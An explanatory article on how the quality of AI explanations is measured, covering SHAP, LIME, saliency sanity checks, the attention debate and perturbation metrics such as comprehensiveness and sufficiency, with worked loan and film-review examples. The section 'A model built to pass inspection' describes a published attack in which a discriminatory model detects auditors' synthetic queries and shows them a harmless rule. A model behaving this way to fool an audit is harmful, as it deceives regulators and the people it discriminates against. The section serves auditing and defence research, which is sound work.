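# Measuring the quality of AI explanations: why there is no standard metric, and what causal tests can show

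## What does it mean to explain an AI model's output?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in numbers, words or pixels and produces a score, a label or a text. Some models are short enough for a person to read and follow. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But the most accurate models are often collections of many decision trees, or neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can follow by reading them. Researchers therefore build methods that produce something smaller that people can read, called an explanation.

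Lending is a common example because a US lender that turns down a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega read the law as requiring those reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, lenders mostly fit whichever model predicts best, then run an explanation method on it.

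### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by subtracting debt from annual income, both in thousands of pounds. It takes off 4 points for a missed payment, and another 6 if the applicant also earns less than £35,000. The bank lends at 15 points or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and missed a payment last year scores 30 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 8, so the bank refuses the loan. A typical applicant, with £40,000 of income, £10,000 of debt and no missed payment, scores 30. This rule is short enough to understand without an explanation method, so anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.

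A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For this refusal, the numbers could be −13 for income, −7 for the missed payment and −2 for debt. They add up to −22, which is this applicant's 8 minus the typical applicant's 30.

A rationale selects part of the input as the basis of the output, without assigning numbers. Here it would be income and the missed payment. With debt back at the typical £10,000, the score rises only to 10 and the application is still refused. Neither income nor the missed payment alone would have led to the refusal of an otherwise typical application. Researchers use rationales mostly for text, where *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) defines one as a short yet sufficient part of the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained one component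 to select fragments of a text and another to make the prediction from them. They trained the two together, without any examples of correct rationales.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have accepted the applicant with £5,000 more income (35 − 12 − 4 = 19 points). It would also have accepted the applicant without the missed payment (18 points) or with £7,000 less debt (15 points). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They look for the smallest change that gives the desired result, but add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the smallest change alone, because some facts are easier to alter than others. An applicant can pay off debt, for example, but cannot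 undo a missed payment.

A verbal account gives the reasons in prose, such as "we declined your application because your income is modest for your commitments and your record shows a recent missed payment." Language models increasingly write these accounts. A language model may turn another model's attribution scores into a letter, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to narrating such scores than to replacing attribution methods. A language model may also make the decision itself and then describe its own reasons, which is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer.

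The last kind of explanation, a circuit, concerns the inside of a neural network, which computes in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the score. Suppose the bank had trained a network that learned to compute the rule above. A researcher might find a unit whose activation is near zero for most applicants but rises, lowering the score, when an applicant has both a missed payment and an income under £35,000. That unit and its connections would be a candidate circuit for the extra penalty.

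*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computation graph whose components researchers hypothesise to drive the network's behaviour on a task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these components in a language model can be learned features or whole blocks of a layer. Searching for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. A circuit remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the activations and observes the effect on the output.

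All five accounts are true of the same refusal, but they make different claims. The attribution divides up a gap between two applicants. The counterfactual describes a third applicant, whom the bank would have accepted. The circuit covers every applicant with a low income and a missed payment. A test built for one kind of explanation may therefore not apply to another. Sun (2026) gives an example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A tester can delete a rationale's words from the input and see whether the prediction changes, but can't do this with a free-text explanation, because it was never part of the input.

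### Where attribution numbers come from

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model with a simple formula that holds only near the case being explained. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes how LIME works on data in a table, such as loan applications. The software generates many made-up applicants with the same average and spread as the real data and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to applicants who are closer to the real applicant whose result is being explained. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

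The explanation depends on which applicants count as close to the refused one. Among those very near, each extra £1,000 of income adds one point. If the fit also gives weight to people above £35,000, the 6-point jump at that income makes the fitted line steeper, so income looks more important. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

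SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, is based on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orderings of the features. To compute it for the loan, we start from the typical applicant, switch the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the score. We repeat this for every possible order and average the changes for each feature.

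| Order of switching | Income | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| income, missed payment, debt | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| debt, income, missed payment | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| debt, missed payment, income | −16 | −4 | −2 |
| missed payment, income, debt | −16 | −4 | −2 |
| missed payment, debt, income | −16 | −4 | −2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−13** | **−7** | **−2** |

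The extra 6-point penalty applies only when there is both a low income and a missed payment, so it is assigned to whichever of them comes later in the order. Averaged over the six orders, each accounts for 3 points of it.

The typical applicant is the baseline here, the set of reference values that stand in for a feature when the method "removes" it. A different baseline can change the scores. If the bank had compared the refused applicant with someone who had also missed a payment, the missed payment would have received zero and income −16. SHAP avoids relying on one reference person by averaging the model's output over the values that the absent features could take. Twenty features have more than two quintillion orderings, too many to run through in practice, so the software estimates the averages by sampling or by a weighted regression much like LIME's.

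Gradient methods measure the slope of the output with respect to each input, meaning how fast the output changes as that input changes by a tiny amount. This takes little computation for a neural network. At an income of £30,000, the slope of the bank's rule is one point per £1,000. That slope predicts that another £5,000 would raise the score from 8 to 13, still a refusal, but it actually raises the score to 19. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a related failure in neural networks. The output can level off around the input, so the slope is zero and the feature gets an attribution of zero, even though moving that feature from its baseline value changed the output. The paper's method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the function has no sudden jumps, the attributions sum to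 the full difference in output between the baseline and the input, as Shapley values do. The bank's rule has a jump, so this result doesn't apply to it as it stands.

### What would make an explanation good?

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. If the bank's letter attributed the refusal to the applicant's short time in their current job, many readers would find that convincing. But the bank's model has no information about jobs, so the explanation would be plausible and unfaithful.

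An explanation can also look bad even though the training data support it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not been trained on. The explanation picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. In the training data, however, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

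Researchers interpret "what the model does" differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input. Two networks could give every applicant the same score but compute it differently internally. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution to be identical for both networks, but a circuit describes the internal computation, so the same circuit could not be accurate for both.

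Most later work on evaluating explanations borrows a three-level scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). At the most demanding level, real users do their real task. For example, loan officers might review a model's refusals with and without explanations, while experimenters count how many wrongful refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include human-written explanations as a comparison.

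A cheaper option is to test people on a simpler task. Members of the public could see an invented applicant together with an explanation, then predict the model's decision or work out what would have to change to reverse it. The cheapest option is to have a computer calculate a proxy, such as how few features the explanation uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question.

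Researchers have mostly not worked in that order. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected automatic metrics from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups and found no consensus on which of these proxies to use.

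### The missing label

Scoring the bank's model is much easier than scoring an explanation of it. The bank sets aside some past loans, has the model predict which borrowers defaulted, and counts the errors using its repayment records, which supply a label, or right answer, for each loan. An explanation usually has no label, because supplying its ground truth, an independently known correct explanation, would require already knowing how the model reached its output.

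Asking experts to write the labels does not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Loan officers can say what they think should count in a lending decision, but a model may have learned something else. Suppose an attribution for a more complicated lending model put most of the weight on the applicant's postcode. The model may be refusing people by neighbourhood, or the attribution method may be wrong, and the result would look the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input data.

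Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, meaning properties that any acceptable attribution should have, and looked for the method that satisfies them. Lundberg and Lee did the same. Both papers contain a proof that only one method meets their requirements, but the requirements differ, and the first proof selects integrated gradients while the second selects Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, since it alone sets the minimum. Shapley values give each input half. The function is completely known and both calculations are correct, but Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

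## Why is a convincing explanation no proof of a faithful one?

Explanations rarely come with labels to score them against. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right is no substitute, because it cannot measure faithfulness. The judges don't know how the model reached its output, so they compare the explanation with their own reasoning and give it a high mark if the two agree, whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring against explanations that people wrote in advance, because an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes too, and nobody can write sensible reasons for a mistake.

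Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "bird", but only because of the branches in the background, which were in most of its training photographs of birds. Most people would prefer a heat map that marks the bird to one that marks the branches, although only the second is faithful.

Dembinsky and colleagues also use a bird photograph to show that a sensible-looking heat map may come from a sound model and a faithful method or from a flawed model and an unfaithful method, and that a viewer can't tell which.

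This matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and the supposed reasons for it. If those reasons are plausible but unfaithful, the judge may weigh factors that played no part in the prediction.

### Heat maps that outlive the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked such maps without relying on anyone's opinion. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal.

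Maps from plain gradients changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. Yet the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, an image filter that uses neither a model nor training data, produced very similar pictures. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird", which may be why people found these maps convincing.

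With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled. The map's rank correlation with the original fell to zero when the comparison included the signs, but stayed high when it ignored them. Someone looking at the picture could easily have missed the change.

Later papers found faults in the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed other tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well, so a method's result depends partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method that outputs random noise gets an excellent score, because two maps of noise do not resemble each other. Gradients in these networks are noisy, which unfairly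 raises their scores.

Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing a network's upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the sky stays irrelevant even when the upper layers are random, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant. When they instead covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and recorded the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. The randomization and blurring tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders.

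Binder and colleagues still accept that a good attribution should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist for researchers, asks for at least one of Adebayo and colleagues' two tests. It warns against strong claims about a model's reasoning from a method that hardly responds to the model's parameters. It seems right to use the tests this way, as a reason to doubt maps that barely change but not as evidence that other maps are faithful.

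### A model built to pass inspection

Unlike the earlier cases, the one in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) involves someone trying to mislead the viewer. A lender, or a supplier of software to courts, wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let a regulator probe it. The regulator can submit inputs and see outputs, and runs LIME or SHAP on them.

Both methods query the model with made-up cases. LIME adds random noise to an applicant's details, and SHAP replaces some of them with typical values. Many of the resulting applicants look unlike any real person, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. Their model uses the detector to apply a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. Because the explanation method depends heavily on made-up cases, it mostly describes the harmless rule.

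They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used nothing but race in the first two and nothing but sex in the third. These are the results when the harmless rule used a single feature:

| Data | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked race or sex first | Decisions that still matched the discriminatory rule in the SHAP attack |
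|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, every decision on real cases still matched the discriminatory rule, but in the attack on SHAP, a quarter of the decisions on the crime data no longer matched it. The SHAP attack also worked less well when the harmless rule combined two features, because SHAP's attributions must add up to a fixed total and tend to spread over several features. With two features, the attack kept race from ranking first in only 67% of the COMPAS cases.

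The attack depends on the detector's ability to tell real cases from made-up ones. When the detector could not do this, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race first. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME, so running both methods gives an auditor only partial protection.

Researchers are still looking for defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack to test whether an automatic metric for explanations would detect it. The metric detected the attack on SHAP in the German credit data but not in COMPAS. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a 2022 paper proved such deception remains possible even when all the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced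 after the fact and doesn't inspect the model directly. An innocent-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence when the party under inspection built the model and stands to gain from passing.

### The dispute over attention

Many neural networks that process text contain an attention mechanism. It gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the network bases its output on the weighted average of its internal representations of the words. Unlike a LIME score, the weight is a number that the network uses. Colouring the words by weight can therefore seem to show the reason for the output.

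Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in two ways in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rankings of words by attention and by gradients agreed only loosely, at about 0.37 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a simpler model that handled each word separately, agreement was about 0.65. They suggest that in the more complex network each word's internal representation also carries information about the words around it, so the weight on "waste" may partly reflect those other words.

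They then looked for different weights that would leave the output unchanged. A network had judged one review to be negative, with most of the attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if both sets of weights give the same answer, a reader has no grounds for naming "waste" as the reason. There were exceptions, such as a network that detected diabetes from hospital notes, where a few telltale words mattered and changing the weights did change the output.

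Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network's attention weights cannot vary freely like this. The network computes them with parameters that it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention hardly mattered on some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so other weights would naturally make little difference there too.

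They therefore trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, the new network was as accurate as the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum distance on their measure.

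Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights from different networks to a much simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original network's attention and 0.503 with attention from a network trained to produce different attention. These substitute weights did worse than equal weights on film reviews, and matched the original weights only on a task about types of anaemia. The original attention evidently contains information about which words matter for the task. But a word can matter for detecting diabetes in general without having influenced the network's output on a particular patient's notes, and a faithful explanation must identify what influenced that output.

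The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They add that their results should worry anyone who hopes to find the single faithful explanation in attention weights. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. Both 2019 papers mainly tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, so their figures do not apply directly to current language models.

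### Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation of unknown faithfulness could still be useful if it helped people make better decisions, but some evidence suggests that explanations may increase trust without improving judgement. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people trusted predictions more readily when these came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments on trust and reliance, using only tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even under these favourable conditions.

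Explanations can make people rely more on a model without improving their decisions. Suppose loan officers review 100 of a model's decisions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, they accept 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. They overturn the other 10 errors, so they end up with 80 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, and again end up with 80 correct. They now agree with the model 96 times instead of 80, but their decisions are no more accurate. If a study measured only how much they said they trusted the model, the explanations would look like a success.

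Even if explanations helped users make better decisions, that would not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs and make better decisions. The highlighting warns them of errors, but it has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Any explanation method will have some of this effect if its explanations tend to look better when the model is right.

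Few papers on explanation methods include a study with people. Suh and colleagues put the share at 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", which left 253 papers to read. They set aside 16 as off topic, and 109 of the remaining 237 had no human study. The search misses papers that mention their participants only in the main text, but Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. However, they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included tests with users. The true share is probably well above 0.7%, at least at those conferences, but still a small minority.

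The studies that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many could measure plausibility at best, because they only asked participants whether they found the output explainable or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

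### Can one test cover both aims?

There are good reasons to consider people too when judging an explanation. A printout of a network's millions of weights would be a perfectly faithful account of it, but useless to someone who wants to know why the bank refused their loan. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which achieves nothing until someone confirms that the recipient understood it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't object to measuring usefulness, as long as nobody reports the result as faithfulness.

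Plausibility may still be the wrong goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that people explain things for many purposes, including teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and justifying a decision. It treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer, and regards pursuing it in AI as an ethical issue. For example, a bank that has to defend its refusals would like applicants to find its reasons convincing, whether or not they are the real ones.

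Simulatability is an attempt to combine the two aims. It measures how well a person can predict the model's output from the input and an explanation. The person has to understand the explanation to use it, and unlike a rating of how convincing the explanation is, the prediction can be checked against the model's actual output. Comparing people who see the explanation with people who see only the input shows how much the explanation adds. If a loan officer predicts the model's refusals no better with the explanations than without them, either the explanations contain nothing useful about the model or the officer can't use what they contain.

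The test can't distinguish these two failures, and success is ambiguous too, because an explanation can reveal the output without revealing the reasons for it. If Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system highlighted punctuation for every refusal and meaningful words for every acceptance, people would soon learn the code and predict every decision correctly, without learning anything about how the model makes them.

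People can also predict a model's decisions correctly from a wrong explanation. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, where most people have low incomes. An explanation based on low income would let a loan officer predict most of the refusals. It would be plausible, easy to understand and likely to do well on simulatability, even though the model does not use income. Someone would find the error only if they tested an applicant with a high income from one of those postcodes, or changed an applicant's postcode and kept the income the same.

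## How is faithfulness measured when the right explanation is unknown?

In most automatic tests of faithfulness, the tester treats the explanation as a claim about how the output responds to changes in the input, then makes some of those changes and checks the claim. For example, the tester might change an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes. This requires neither a known correct explanation nor anyone's opinion of the one being tested. The resulting scores are called perturbation metrics.

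Shanklin and colleagues sort eight faithfulness metrics into three families. The first checks whether the attribution numbers predict how much the model's output changes. The second removes the features that the explanation names, which should lower the model's score, and the third keeps only those features, which should preserve it.

An invented model is small enough to try all of this by hand. It gives the probability that a film review is positive, using three words. Let x1 be 1 if the review contains "must" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x2 and x3 do the same for "charming" and "see". The score is

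s = 0.1 + 0.6·x1·x3 + 0.2·x2

A review containing "must", "see" and "charming" scores 0.9. "Must" and "see" add 0.6 together but nothing separately, and "charming" adds 0.2. Removing a word means setting its x to 0.

### Do the numbers predict the change?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use an attribution as a forecast. The tester changes the input, multiplies each feature's change by its attribution, and adds up the results to get a predicted drop in the score. Running the model on the changed input gives the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

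infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here x is the input, φ is the list of attributions, and I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature. A lower score is better, and zero means every forecast was right.

The Shapley values for the review are 0.3 for "must", 0.2 for "charming" and 0.3 for "see". Suppose the tester removes one word at a time. The predicted drops are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, but the actual drops are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, because losing either half of "must see" loses the whole 0.6. The infidelity is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06. Attributions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 would have had an infidelity of 0. But if the tester removes all three words at once, the score drops by 0.8, which is the sum of the Shapley values, so their infidelity is 0. The other attributions add up to 1.4 and have an infidelity of 0.36.

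Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is occlusion, which reports the drop from removing each feature alone. It is the gradient if the tester makes tiny changes to single features, and the Shapley value if the tester removes random subsets of features with a particular weighting. They see this as an advantage, since anyone who can say which changes matter to them can derive a suitable explanation. For photographs, they suggest removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel usually reveal what it looked like. A low infidelity therefore shows only how well an explanation accounts for the kind of change the tester chose.

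*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposes a looser test called faithfulness correlation. The tester removes many random subsets of features, all the same size, and adds up the attributions of the removed features each time. The tester then calculates the correlation between these sums and the drops in the model's score, where 1 is the best result.

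A correlation ignores scale. When the tester removes single words, the Shapley values get a perfect 1, although they predict only half the drop for two of the three words. Pairs of words give a very different result:

| Words removed | Sum of Shapley values | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| "must", "charming" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "must", "see" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "charming", "see" | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The largest sum now goes with the smallest drop, and the correlation is −1. The model and attributions are the same, but the result went from the best possible to the worst because the tester removed two words at a time instead of one. Using only three subsets exaggerates the swing, but it happens because two features count only together, which is common in real models. Real inputs also have far too many subsets to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them and concede that the resulting estimate may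 be inaccurate.

### Removing what the explanation names

A rationale has no numbers to use as a forecast, but a tester can still delete it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, call the result comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

R is the rationale, and s is the probability of the class the model predicted from the full text. A high value means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. A negative value means its confidence rose, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for the prediction.

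To score an attribution this way, researchers must choose how many top-ranked words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for words chosen at random. The random words serve as a control because deleting almost anything from a text can lower the probability a little. Attention weights did worse than LIME on this test of faithfulness but better on plausibility, because they agreed more closely with the passages that people had marked.

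For images, the usual version is a deletion curve. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove pixels from most to least important according to the heat map and plot how the probability of the predicted class changes. A steep fall gives a small area under the curve and indicates a good heat map. The researchers wanted a test that didn't compare heat maps with boxes drawn by people, because a faithful map may mark the background instead of the object.

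Other measures in this family disturb the features differently. One that Shanklin and colleagues describe adds random noise to the top-ranked features instead of removing them. It counts a change in the score in either direction as evidence for the explanation, whereas comprehensiveness counts only a fall.

### Keeping only what it names

The reverse test deletes everything except the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

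sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Despite the name, a lower sufficiency value is better, because it means the model gives nearly the same score from the rationale alone as from the full text. An insertion curve applies the same idea to images. It starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in order of importance. If the heat map is good, the model's probability rises early.

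Suppose one explanation of the film review is the word "must" and another is the word "charming". Removing "must" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the comprehensiveness of "must" is 0.6. Keeping only "must" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so its sufficiency is 0.8. "Charming" has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.6. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, so the two measures rank the explanations in opposite order.

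Both results are correct. Most of the model's score depends on "must", but "must" has no effect without "see". "Charming" contributes less, but it does so without help from other words. A longer rationale containing both "must" and "see" avoids the conflict, with a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2. But the length of rationales has to be limited, because one consisting of the whole review would get the best possible result on both metrics (0.8 and 0) without explaining anything.

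Deletion and insertion curves can conflict in the same way. Suppose two attributions both rank "must" first, but one ranks "charming" second and the other ranks "see" second. The one with "charming" second does better on the deletion curve, because deleting "see" changes nothing once "must" is gone. The one with "see" second does better on the insertion curve, because restoring "see" next to "must" raises the score to 0.7.

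*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related trade-off for images: sharply focused heat maps do better on deletion, and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first few steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion.

Papers don't always define these terms the same way. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) keeps the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency but records only whether the predicted label changes. Its sufficiency formula gives a rationale 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so higher is better. If a review counts as positive above 0.5, neither "must" alone nor "charming" alone keeps the positive label, so both score 0. Sufficiency scores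 from different papers may therefore measure different quantities and run in opposite directions. Shanklin and colleagues also construct a case in which infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each rank a different explanation best, even with the original formulas.

### What should replace a removed feature?

So far, removing a word has meant setting it to 0. But if nearly every film review contains the word "see", a typical review makes a better comparison than an empty one. The baseline is then (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0), and "removing" a word means giving it the value it has in the typical review, so "see" stays at 1.

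With this baseline the Shapley values are 0.6 for "must", 0.2 for "charming" and 0 for "see". "See" previously had as much credit as "must" and now has none, though the model and the review are the same as before. Both lists add up to 0.8, so that check can't tell them apart. The new baseline also settles the conflict between the two rationales:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness, baseline (0, 0, 0) | Sufficiency, baseline (0, 0, 0) | Comprehensiveness, baseline (0, 0, 1) | Sufficiency, baseline (0, 0, 1) |
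|---|---|---|---|---|
| "must" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "charming" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

"Must" alone now scores 0.7, because "see" is always there to complete it, and both metrics prefer it.

Neither baseline comes from the model, which scores any combination of words but doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent. Zero isn't necessarily neutral either. In a photograph, zero is black, and Petsiuk and colleagues show a classifier that recognised white sheep but mistook a black one for a cow. Painting part of a sheep black could give that classifier evidence for a cow.

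Bhatt and colleagues list several competing proposals for what should replace a feature removed from the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using values from an input for which the model's output is close to zero. Others use the average of the training data, or have a second model generate a plausible replacement.

Sometimes the purpose of the explanation narrows the choice of reference. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley values to choose the reasons in a refusal notice. The researchers' example compares the refused applicant with a profile that is better than most on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. They point out that the official interpretation of the US rules gives, as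 one example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

Changing the baseline could change the reasons in the bank's letter in the first section. When the comparison was with the typical applicant, debt had an attribution of −2. If the comparison is instead with someone who earns £35,000, owes £20,000, has missed no payments and just passes with 15 points, income gets −8, the missed payment gets −7 and debt gets +8. The refused applicant's £12,000 debt, which was a small reason for the refusal under the first baseline, now counts in their favour.

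### Inputs unlike anything in training

Any baseline can produce inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. A classifier learns from whole photographs and complete sentences, not from pictures with grey holes or reviews reduced to "a charming see". If the score falls, the missing part may have been important, or the model may be behaving erratically on an unfamiliar input.

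Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a drop in accuracy can come from altered images being unfamiliar to the network. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on images altered this way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network couldn't use because it had never seen such images.

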